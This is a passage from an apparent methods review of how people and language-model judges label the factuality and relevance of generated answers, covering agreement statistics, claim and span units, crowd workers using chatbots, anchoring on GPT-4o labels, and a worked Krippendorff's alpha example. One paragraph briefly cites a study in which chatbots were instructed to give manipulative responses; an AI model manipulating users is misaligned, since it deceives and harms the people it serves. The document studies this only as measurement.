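| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

On relevance, 0.71 means that two physicians gave the same rating to about 81% of whole answers, and 0.32 means that they did so for about 55% of sentences. The instructions partly explain the difference, because they define a relevant answer as one that addresses all the concerns in the question. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. The sentence "Accutane, also known as isotretinoin, is not an antibiotic" addresses only the first concern. One physician could rate it relevant because it belongs in the answer, and another could mark it down because it doesn't mention the baby. Physicians rating the whole answer don't have to choose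 between these interpretations.

The higher agreement on correctness is harder to interpret, because nearly all the sentences were correct. Sentences averaged 0.98 for correctness in GPT-4's answers, 0.93 in Llama's and 0.99 in the doctors'. If these are the shares of sentences that physicians rated as correct, two physicians who picked the incorrect ones at random would still have given matching ratings about 94% of the time. A kappa of 0.90 corresponds to matching ratings 93% of the time. The physicians agreed that most sentences were correct, but the kappa doesn't show that they agreed on which ones were wrong.

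The same calculation strengthens the result on relevance. The physicians' ratings matched 81% of the time for whole answers, above the predicted rate of roughly 76%, but only 55% of the time for sentences, below the predicted rate of roughly 60%.

The scores themselves are better evidence for judging facts by sentence. When physicians rated whole answers for correctness, the doctors' replies scored 0.78, well below GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). When the same physicians rated individual sentences, the doctors' replies scored 0.99, the highest of the three. The physicians found almost nothing incorrect in the sentences, so they can't have marked the whole answers down mainly for false statements.

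Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians confused length and detail with accuracy. The doctors' answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens, though GPT-4's were only slightly longer, at 124. Alternatively, the physicians may have thought an answer left something out. They could lower the whole answer's rating for that, but they had no sentence to mark. Under either explanation, the whole-answer correctness ratings included complaints about things other than correctness, while the sentence ratings mostly excluded them.

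Ratings of risk communication had a similar problem. To judge it, a physician has to notice that an answer lacks a warning and decide whether it needs one. Agreement was low with both units.

### Time, sampling and the machine judge

Rating an answer sentence by sentence took an average of 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for rating it as a whole. The team therefore tested whether rating three sentences instead of six would be enough. The three-sentence scores had a rank correlation of more than 0.8 with the six-sentence scores, though some of this correlation is automatic because the three sentences were among the six. Rating three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer. For correctness, the three-sentence scores still varied less between physicians than the whole-answer ratings did.

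Checking three sentences from each answer may be enough to estimate a system's average accuracy, but it can't show that a particular answer is free of errors. If one of an answer's six sentences is wrong, a random sample of three misses it half the time.

The physicians also rated six answers again at the end of the study, to show how consistent each of them was. On correctness, they gave the same rating 97.2% of the time for whole answers and 86.4% for sentences. On relevance, they did so 86.1% of the time for whole answers and 63.9% for sentences. They were more consistent by sentence only on risk communication, at 66.7% compared with 47.2% for whole answers. With so few answers, none of these differences was statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that sentence labels are more stable for facts.

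The team gave GPT-4o nearly the same instructions and found that it agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other. Judging each sentence separately raised GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians on correctness when the team used the three-point ratings, but lowered it on relevance. When the team combined the sentence ratings into a verdict, agreement was lower on all three questions than with whole-answer instructions. The unit that suits people may not suit a machine judge, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

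The study was also limited to questions about primary care, and the team hired its six physicians through a freelance website, where it could do only limited checks on their credentials. Bologna and colleagues also warn that sentence ratings can miss errors between sentences, and they give dosages as an example.

These results and the meaning of the labels favour one relevance label for the whole answer and a fact label for each sentence, as in the 2023 medical scheme. The main reason for the single relevance label is annotator agreement, while sentence-level fact labels are useful mainly because they show where an error is and separate it from complaints about length or omissions.

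### LongEval and the effect of averaging

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) had made a similar comparison earlier, for summarization. It found 44 papers in which people judged long summaries, and in 37 of those papers, people judged each summary as a whole. It compared this practice with yes-or-no judgements of shorter units, mostly clauses. It split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation because whole sentences contained too much information. A summary's score was the share of its units that agreed with the source document.

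Three annotators judged each of 120 summaries. For summaries of science fiction stories, the average standard deviation between their scores, on a 100-point scale, fell from 18.5 for whole summaries to 6.8 for the smaller units. For summaries of biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. The biomedical comparison is probably fairer, because the whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier study with different annotators.

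Averaging accounts for some of the improvement. If two annotators each reject two of 20 clauses, both give the summary 90%, even if they reject different clauses. A small spread in scores therefore doesn't show that annotators found the same errors. A small spread is still useful for comparing systems. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues also tried judging a random half of each summary's units. The order of the summaries stayed similar (a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.89), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%. Judging half the units saves less than half the time, because annotators must first get to know the source. In a separate test on the stories, the median time per unit was 116 seconds for the first five units and 41 seconds over the whole task.

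### Claims and question-and-answer pairs

Judging each claim separately solves the problem of the sentence about 1908 and Sundays, but someone has to split the answer into claims first. A program often does this, and it may not produce the same list twice. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two runs of the same scoring program produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two authors also checked 300 of the extracted claims and agreed that 24 weren't claims.

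People seem to be more consistent. In *VISTA*, an average of 75% of the claims listed by either of two annotators were listed by both. But the annotators started from claims that a program had suggested, which would have made their lists more alike.

Annotators can also disagree on the labels for smaller units. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checked 129 facts from machine-written medical conclusions against published reviews. They agreed on the labels for 69% of the facts, after spending about six minutes on each. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to check each claim.

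A claim also provides less context for judging relevance than a sentence does. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used a language model to remove irrelevant claims from the score. The share of supported claims fell by 4–7 percentage points for biographies and 11–15 points for answers to other requests, because many of the removed claims were true. People checked a sample and found that only 55% of the claims the model had removed were irrelevant, while 99% of those it had kept were relevant.

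Even a short claim can mix true and false information. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, use the example of a news article about a man who had measles when he died, although the cause of death was still unknown. The claim "The man died of measles" combines the true information that he died with an unsupported cause. Their method, QASemConsistency, divides it into two questions with answers:

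- "Who died? A man" is supported.
- "How someone died? From measles" is not supported.

Each pair covers one detail of an action or event, such as who took part, when it happened or why. A program generates the pairs, and annotators decide whether the reference supports each one. For 27% of the actions and events in the dataset, the reference supported some pairs but not others.

The choice of unit can change the score a lot. One summary of the measles article gets 1/5 when a language model divides it into claims and 7/12 when Cattan and colleagues divide it into the pairs they print. The higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The summary wrongly says the post-mortem was meant to find out how the man caught measles, rather than what killed him, and this one mistake accounts for three of the five unsupported pairs. The pair "Who was examined? A man who died of measles" counts as supported,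 even though it repeats the unsupported claim that measles killed him.

Three crowd workers judged each of about 3,100 question-and-answer pairs. Their agreement was between 0.67 and 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient that corrects for chance. The researchers also asked people which of two summaries was more consistent with its source. These preferences had a correlation of 0.73 with differences in the question-and-answer scores, and 0.11 with differences in scores based on highlighted words. That test used only 37 pairs of summaries. In a second test, on 16 pairs of biographies, the claim scores did about as well as the question-and-answer scores.

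### Spans, and rewriting as an alternative

Annotators often highlight different words for the same error, even though highlighting seems the most direct way to locate it. For *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), two people marked unsupported spans in each of nearly 18,000 responses. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

Agreement on responses is well above chance. About 43% of responses contained an unsupported span, so two people who marked that share at random would agree about 51% of the time. But agreement can be high even when annotators disagree about what is wrong with a response, because two annotators who find different errors in it still agree that it contains an error.

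An example from RAGTruth shows why it is difficult to decide which span to mark. According to the source, weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy are suitable for good ultrasound pictures, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response recommends an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotation marks that whole phrase. An annotator could just as well mark only "20 and 32", since changing the numbers would correct the error. Changing "best" to "good" would also correct it, so an annotator could instead mark only "best".

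*Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit in such cases. Each span's score is the share of its characters that the other annotator also marked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two annotators' average scores. If one person marks the whole phrase and another marks only "best", the short span scores 100% and the long one scores 4/58, or about 7%. Their F1 is 0.13, although both noticed the same mistake. If one marks "best" and the other marks the numbers, their F1 is 0.

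In the same study, crowd workers marked errors in texts such as weather reports and football reports. The average F1 score between workers was 0.21, or 0.13 when a match also required the same error type. Differences in where spans begin and end can explain only part of this low agreement. The researchers reviewed 108 of the workers' annotations and found only 45.3% fully correct. They also consider span marking unsuitable for omissions, because there is nothing to highlight.

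Liu and colleagues tried asking annotators to correct answers instead of marking them. They used 150 Chinese answers from a dataset in which other people had already highlighted the errors. Forty participants each rewrote 15 answers, so that four people worked on every answer, and a word processor recorded what they deleted. The researchers treated the deleted text as erroneous. Agreement on which tokens were wrong was 0.756, against 0.462 for the original highlighting. (Another passage in the paper gives about 0.80 for the rewriting.)

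Rewriting also appeared to uncover more errors. On average, all four participants deleted the same 157 tokens per answer, while everyone in the original study had highlighted the same 30. Liu and colleagues think that rewriting keeps people's attention on the facts. It also forces them to produce a version that makes sense, so they can't stop after marking one suspicious word.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because its participants checked facts with Google or GPT-4o, whereas the original annotators used Wikipedia. The original study also had up to six annotators per answer, which makes unanimity harder. Agreement in the original study was 0.462, below the 0.5 that coin tosses would produce on average, perhaps because some annotators habitually highlighted long passages and others only a few words.

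A deletion is also an imperfect sign of an error. The participant who corrected the answer about David Sandberg deleted the whole sentence about the Palme d'Or because it no longer belonged once the first sentence named a different film. Counting deleted tokens would record that whole sentence as false.

### Combining sentence labels into an answer label

Researchers who label sentences often want a result for the whole answer as well. They can fail an answer if any sentence is wrong, or they can report the share of sentences that are right. Suppose that each sentence has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others:

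| Sentences in the answer | Chance that all are right | Average share right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 6 | 74% | 95% |
| 12 | 54% | 95% |

If each sentence has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a six-sentence answer has a 0.95^6, or about 74%, chance of containing no errors. When any error fails the whole answer, a model that writes 12 sentences therefore scores much worse than one that writes three, even if their sentences are equally reliable. For 95% of six-sentence answers to pass, each sentence would need a 99.1% chance of being right.

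Real errors are not independent. A model that misunderstands a trial may get several sentences wrong in the same answer, which leaves more of its other answers free of errors if the overall error rate is the same. If every six-sentence answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, 95% of them would pass. The average across sentences would still be 95%, so it can't distinguish a model that occasionally writes a completely false answer from one that often makes a single mistake.

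The any-error rule makes sense when one mistake can do serious harm, such as a wrong dose. It is less useful for measuring improvement, because an answer with six errors and an answer with one both fail. An average records the difference, but it gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong publication year. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their own average has this problem and suggest that some units could count for more, though they expect people to disagree about which ones.

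Annotators' mistakes also affect the two rules differently. If an annotator wrongly rejects 2% of correct sentences, flawless answers score 98% on average, but about 11% of flawless six-sentence answers fail under the any-error rule. Sampling makes answers more likely to pass under that rule. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being correct, checking only three of the six raises the pass rate from 74% to 86%, even though the answers are the same.

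When several people label the same answer, the order of the steps can decide the result. Suppose each of three annotators finds a different sentence wrong:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Answer under the any-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Wrong | Right | Right | Fails |
| Annotator B | Right | Wrong | Right | Fails |
| Annotator C | Right | Right | Wrong | Fails |
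| Majority for each sentence | Right | Right | Right | Passes |

If the researchers first combine each annotator's labels into one verdict on the answer, the answer fails unanimously. If they first take a majority vote on each sentence, it passes. The first method suits a search for possible errors that someone will check again, while the second is better for counting errors that at least two people agree on.

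Sentence labels can also be averaged in two ways. If one answer has two sentences, one of them wrong, and another has ten correct sentences, the answers score 50% and 100%. Averaging those scores gives 75%, while counting all 12 sentences together gives 92%. The first method weights every answer equally, and the second gives longer answers more weight.

None of these rules works well for relevance. Requiring every sentence to address the question would penalize useful background. The CQA-Eval rule has the same loophole as judging an answer by its best part. An average would fall whenever a model added an explanation that annotators thought unnecessary. If annotators judge the relevance of the whole answer separately, there is no need to choose among these rules.

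Readers can't tell which of these choices a study made unless it reports them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts and found that many didn't make clear what the annotators measured and how. If researchers publish each annotator's label for each sentence, others can recalculate the results under a different rule.

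## Who does the labelling: crowd workers, experts and models

Each label in the 2023 medical scheme requires something different from the annotator:

| Label to decide on | What the annotator mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Query-Inconsistent | To read the question |
| Tangential or Entailed | To read the question closely and, if it is technical, to know the field |
| Generic | To know the scheme's rules on advice, opinions and vague statements |
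| Fact-Consistent, with the passage supplied | To read the whole passage carefully |
| Fact-Inconsistent | To search well enough to rule out support, and to understand what the search turns up |

An approval rate, such as the 95% that Ji and colleagues required, is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. Requiring a high rate can screen out people whose work clients often rejected, but it can't show whether a worker knows any medicine or can search for evidence, because the past tasks may have required neither. It is also a weak test of careful reading, since clients usually don't know the correct labels and so can't easily reject wrong ones.

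### Workers who use chatbots

Workers with high approval rates may still use a language model to do the work. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform that Ji and colleagues had used two years earlier. On both, they admitted only people in the United States with approval rates above 98%. They flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants as probable users of a language model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, so some may have been working together.

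The researchers flagged people who admitted to using a model or who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere. Neither sign is proof, and the second would be of little use in a labelling task, because a worker can copy a medical answer into a chatbot, read the output and click a button without pasting anything back. The survey percentages therefore can't be applied to labelling, where model use could be less common or harder to detect.

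Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowd workers to write text. Of those 100, 44 had noticed responses written by models, and unusually fast work was one of the two signs they mentioned most often. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using models took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

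The usual precautions have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants used a model, and 29.4% of the responses were nearly worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. A multiple-choice question about a paragraph in the survey worked better than expected. Every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected model users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. They think that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked at random on the rest. Such a question catches careless workers but would miss a worker who gave every question to a chatbot.

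A worker who secretly copies a model's labels may agree with human coders more often than an honest worker does. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts from earlier political and social research. They consistently agreed with the human coders less than language models did. A researcher who kept the workers with the highest agreement could therefore select those who had used a model, and might then use their labels to test another model.

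### Medical experts and laypeople

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much medical knowledge helps by comparing 30 people who had studied health or medicine with 30 who had not. All were native English speakers in the United kingdom, recruited through Prolific. The questions came from the health query collections HealthQA, LiveQA and MedicationQA. GPT-3.5 had written false answers to most of them, following instructions to contradict a known fact, the question or the answer itself.

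The team divided 500 questions and answers into ten batches of 50. Three experts and three laypeople judged each batch and had two hours for it, or just over two minutes per answer. They decided whether each answer contained a hallucination. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for false answers and for sound ones:

| Questions from | Experts, accuracy | Laypeople, accuracy | Experts, macro-F1 | Laypeople, macro-F1 |
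|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 81% | 67% | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| LiveQA | 59% | 51% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| MedicationQA | 73% | 58% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The experts did better on all three collections, but not very well. About three quarters of the answers in the full dataset are false. If the sample had the same proportion, someone who called every answer false would have been right 71–75% of the time, more often than the experts on LiveQA and about as often on MedicationQA. But that person's macro-F1 would be only about 0.43, because they would mislabel every answer that wasn't false.

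Some of the labels counted as expert errors may have been right. The correct label depended on what GPT-3.5 had been told to write, so if it was asked for a false answer and failed to produce one, an expert who accepted the answer would be marked wrong. Agarwal and colleagues report that the experts confirmed the intended labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. That doesn't fit the table, because with these proportions a kappa of 0.83 requires at least 87% of the labels to match.

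Knowledge explains only part of the gap between experts and laypeople. When asked how they had reached their verdicts, the experts said they drew on what they knew and also looked things up on sites such as UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. Laypeople with a list of good sources might close part of the gap. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, did no better than laypeople overall in the study.

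### Training, pilot rounds and test items

Training can teach annotators the rules of a scheme, and a pilot round can show where the rules are unclear. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ANT-A, a benchmark built with both. Its seven datasets have 1,500 items each, on subjects from billing to medical privacy. For each dataset, ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items. The team collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each item without seeing the others' labels.

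Agreement in the final round still varied greatly between tasks. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for sorting billing cases into 31 categories, but 0.39 for a yes-or-no judgement about the privacy of medical information. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to real difficulty rather than unclear rules, which is plausible. But they had no comparison group that skipped the pilot, so it is unclear how much the pilot helped. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study of factual claims, agreement rose with each practice round, though the annotators also discussed their disagreements.

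A pilot can also supply test items, which are questions with known answers that researchers mix in with the real ones. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers label quotes from community conversations by theme. They chose test items on which nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed. In the main study, workers failed 11.6% of these checks.

This failure rate doesn't necessarily mean the workers were careless. For one set of conversations, 13 or 14 of the 15 people in the pilot had agreed on each test item, so 7–13% of them would have failed it. For the other set, 10–25% would have. Test items with near-unanimous answers can catch people who don't read the text or the instructions, but they are too easy to show who can tell a tangential answer from a direct one. Harder test items would need experts to agree on the answers.

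### The TREC 2024 support study

Even trained annotators make mistakes when they only have to compare a sentence with a passage. In 2024, the Text Retrieval Conference set a task for systems that search a collection of web pages and write answers with citations. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared human judgements of those citations with GPT-4o's. The study covered 45 systems and 36 queries. For each sentence, the judge read the first passage that the sentence cited and chose a label:

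- **Full support:** the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support:** the passage is irrelevant and supports none of it.

A sentence without a citation automatically counted as having no support. The scheme has no label for a passage that contradicts the sentence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology trained the human judges. For 22 queries they labelled from scratch. For the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it. The shorter conference version, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), gives the full breakdown of matches, from which these figures come:

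| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 22 | 14 |
| Sentences labelled | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Person and GPT-4o chose the same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One chose partial support, the other full or none | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| One chose full support, the other none | 7.4% | 7.6% |

Chance explains little of the difference, because judges who assigned labels at random in these proportions would match about 34% of the time in the first condition and 35% in the second. People who couldn't see GPT-4o's labels were stricter than the model, rating support lower than it did for 31% of sentences and higher for 13%.

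The disagreements mattered less for comparing systems. The researchers scored full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, and ranked the systems by their average scores. When people labelled from scratch, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 between the human and GPT-4o rankings. With editing it was 0.79, even though the labels matched more closely. The ranking with editing used fewer queries, which makes it less stable.

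To find out who was right, the team took 537 sentences on which the person and GPT-4o had disagreed and gave them to another human judge, who labelled them from scratch:

| The independent judge agreed with | From scratch | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The original human judge | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. The check is evidence against assuming that a human label is right whenever a model disagrees with it. But it relies on one person and leaves out the sentences on which the original judge and GPT-4o had agreed. If the independent judge had confirmed all of those labels, that judge would have matched GPT-4o on about 78% of the from-scratch sentences and the original judges on about 70%. These figures are upper limits, because the original judge and GPT-4o might have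 made the same mistake on some sentences.

Many of the human errors came from careless reading. For example, one judge chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Judges also sometimes chose "full support" when the passage contained nothing relevant, and the researchers suspect that these judges were relying on memory. GPT-4o made different errors, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing, or choosing "partial support" because the passage was on a similar theme.

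### Anchoring on the machine's label

Showing judges GPT-4o's label could raise agreement in two ways. Judges might reread a line they had overlooked and correct an error, or they might accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen themselves, which is called anchoring. The two conditions also used different queries, so the 14 edited ones may have been easier.

The independent check allows a rough test of the first explanation. If the queries were equally hard and editing removed only disagreements in which the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o, that judge would side with the original judges in about 49% of the remaining disagreements and with GPT-4o in about 23%. Instead, the independent judge sided with GPT-4o in 52% and with the original judges in 37%, fairly close to the from-scratch figures. This suggests that the original judges often gave way whether or not GPT-4o was right.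 Mild disagreements also fell by almost half, while those between full and no support stayed the same, so the judges seem to have accepted labels close to their own and overruled those that were far off.

Schroeder and colleagues tested anchoring directly, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In their main experiment, people labelled the same 200 quotes with or without suggestions from GPT-4. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81–87% with them. GPT-4's F1 against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made annotators more confident.

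Identifying themes in a conversation leaves more room for interpretation than judging whether a passage supports a statement, so anchoring is probably weaker in fact checks. But it can affect any dataset that starts from machine labels, as ANAH and MedFact did. Anchoring also raises agreement between annotators, because they all see the same suggestion. In the experiment, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and the labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

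One safeguard is to show the machine's label only after the annotator has recorded a judgement, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what people's words reveal about them. This keeps the independent label and still allows corrections. In that study, annotators had missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian, and a model identified it. For most labels, annotators had originally found only about half of the cases in the final version, though this figure comes from items chosen because people and the model had disagreed. Another option is to keep the two sets of labels apart. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and a newer model labelled support separately.

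### When machine judges agree with one another

Researchers often use several machine judges and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. This works if the judges make mistakes on different questions. If three judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though the judges always agree.

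Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found signs of shared errors. Part of their study used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in Indian languages, each with scores from three people and five models. The table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores:

| What they scored | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
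| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

In the first two rows, models agree with each other about as well as people do, but a model and a person agree only 58% and 66% as well as two people do, respectively. For checkable requirements, the figure is 88%. Averaging over more model judges didn't close the gap, because the average moved towards what the models had in common.

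When models chose the better of two answers to health questions, they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.445 and with people at 0.128. The human labels for that part had been merged into one set, so there is no figure for how well people agreed with each other. A kappa of 0.128 is low, but agreement between people might not have been much higher.

In the TREC study, a second model, Llama 3.1, also relabelled the disputed sentences from the from-scratch condition. It had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original human judges. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models agreed more with one another than with manual labels, by far more than random errors could explain. These results don't prove that the models were wrong. On the TREC sentences, the independent human also sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Models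 may agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake, and only a check against better evidence can show which.

### Testing a model against uncertain human labels

Under ANT-A, a model's label counts as right if at least two of the five annotators chose it, rather than only if it matches a single human label treated as the truth. Ke and colleagues built a system of several cooperating models that scored 4.5 percentage points higher on this measure than the best alternative they tested. They also report that it came within two points of human agreement on average, measured by Fleiss' kappa on a 100-point scale.

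The two-of-five rule makes sense when more than one label is defensible, but it is lenient when there are only two labels. If people split three to two, the model is counted as right whichever label it picks. If five people and a model all guessed at random, the model would be counted as right 81% of the time. A high score on a dataset with low human agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model understands the task. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. This test is also more lenient when people disagree, so the paper uses simulations to check whether a random labeller could pass. The random labeller never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2.

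A stricter rule doesn't help if the human labels are wrong. Suppose that people labelled 100 sentences as supported or unsupported and were right about 85 of them:

| Model | Correct labels | Labels that match the human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100 | 85 |
| Makes the same 15 errors as the people | 85 | 100 |
| Makes 15 errors on other sentences | 85 | 70 |

When a test uses human annotations as the reference, a model that copies the human errors gets the highest score, above a model that labels everything correctly. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges this as a limit of all such tests.

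Comparing a model's labels with human labels can still show whether the model labels roughly as another person would, provided that the people worked independently and the comparison is fair. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, compare a model and a person with the same two other people, because a model compared with the average of three people looks better than a person compared with one colleague. To show that a model is more accurate than the annotators, researchers need a better source of truth, such as specialists with more time and evidence. Those specialists should review some of the items on which the model and the annotators agree, as well as those on which they differ, because any errors the model shares with the annotators will be among the agreed items.

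## How Krippendorff's alpha is calculated

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of label pairs that match. Three annotators who label the same answer produce three pairs. Here are invented labels for ten answers under the 2023 scheme:

| Answers | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Matching pairs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | 3 of 3 |
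| 7 and 8 | Tangential | Tangential | Tangential | 3 of 3 |
| 9 | Entailed | Entailed | Tangential | 1 of 3 |
| 10 | Entailed | Tangential | Query-Inconsistent | 0 of 3 |

In total, 25 of the 30 pairs match, or 83%.

That percentage is hard to interpret, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. If each label is equally likely, two people labelling at random match half the time with two labels and one time in six with six labels. Agreement of 60% would therefore be poor with two labels and fairly good with six. Random labels match more often if both people favour the same one. In the example, 70% of the labels are Entailed, and annotators who assigned these 30 labels at random would match about 55% of the time.

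The same problem arises in *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), a study that asked people which of several chatbot responses was the most manipulative. When two annotators compared an ordinary response with one the chatbot had been instructed to make manipulative, they agreed 59% of the time. Annotators picked the instructed response in 72% of ratings, and two people who picked it that often at random would agree 60% of the time. The 59% is therefore no evidence that annotators found the same responses manipulative.

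Zero percent agreement has no clear meaning either. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that annotators who work independently would almost never disagree about every item.

### The formula

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort material such as newspaper articles into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

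α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If every answer has the same number of labels and all mismatches count equally, D_o is the share of pairs of labels on the same answer that don't match. D_e is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all the labels in the dataset. It therefore depends on how often annotators used each label, regardless of which answers they gave it to.

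In symbols, the two terms are:

D_o = (1/n) Σ o_ck δ²_ck

D_e = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck

Here c and k stand for any two labels, and Σ means adding over all combinations of them, in both orders. The total number of labels assigned is n, and n_c is the number of times that annotators used label c. How often c and k occur together on the same item is given by o_ck. The distance between the two labels is δ²_ck. For nominal labels, which have no order, it is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ. The formula for D_e contains n − 1 because, after one label is drawn, the second is drawn from the n − 1 that remain.

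### The ten answers step by step

The annotators used Entailed 21 times, Tangential eight times and Query-Inconsistent once, so n is 30.

To find o_ck, list the pairs of labels for each answer in both orders. An answer with three labels has six such pairs. Each pair counts as 1/(3 − 1), or one half, so the answer adds three to the table, one for each of its labels. Each unanimously entailed answer adds three to the cell for Entailed and Entailed. Answer 9 adds one to that cell and one to each of the two cells that combine Entailed with Tangential. Answer 10 adds one half to each of the six cells for mismatches. The result is what Krippendorff calls a coincidence matrix:

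| | Entailed | Tangential | Query-Inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 19 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Tangential | 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Query-Inconsistent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 1 | 30 |

The matches are on the diagonal and add up to 25. The other cells add up to 5, so D_o is 5/30, or 0.167.

The probability that two slips match is (21 × 20 + 8 × 7 + 1 × 0) / (30 × 29) = 476/870 ≈ 0.547. D_e is therefore 1 − 0.547 = 0.453.

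Alpha is 1 − 0.167/0.453, or 0.63. The annotators disagreed roughly 37% as often as they would have by chance. Alpha doesn't depend on which annotator chose which label, so swapping the labels of B and C on answer 10 would leave it unchanged.

### What the values mean

Alpha is 1 when the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0, and it is 0 when annotators disagree as often as they would if someone randomly shuffled the labels among the answers.

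A negative alpha means that the annotators disagreed more often than expected by chance. Suppose two annotators judge ten answers, five of them direct and five tangential, and one annotator has swapped the two labels. They disagree about every answer, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 1. Each label occurs ten times, so the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is 0.526 and alpha is −0.90. Krippendorff attributes negative values to systematic disagreement of this kind or to sampling error. Sampling error is the more likely explanation for small negative values. Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, report one alpha of −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.09.

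If all the labels are the same, D_o and D_e are both 0, so the formula divides 0 by 0 and alpha is undefined. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) sets alpha to 0 in that case. Although the annotators agreed perfectly, labels that never vary can't show whether the annotators can tell one kind of answer from another.

### Missing labels

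Alpha doesn't require every annotator to label every item. If an item has m labels, each of its pairs counts as 1/(m − 1), so each label still adds one to the table. An item with a single label has no pairs, so it doesn't count toward D_o or D_e.

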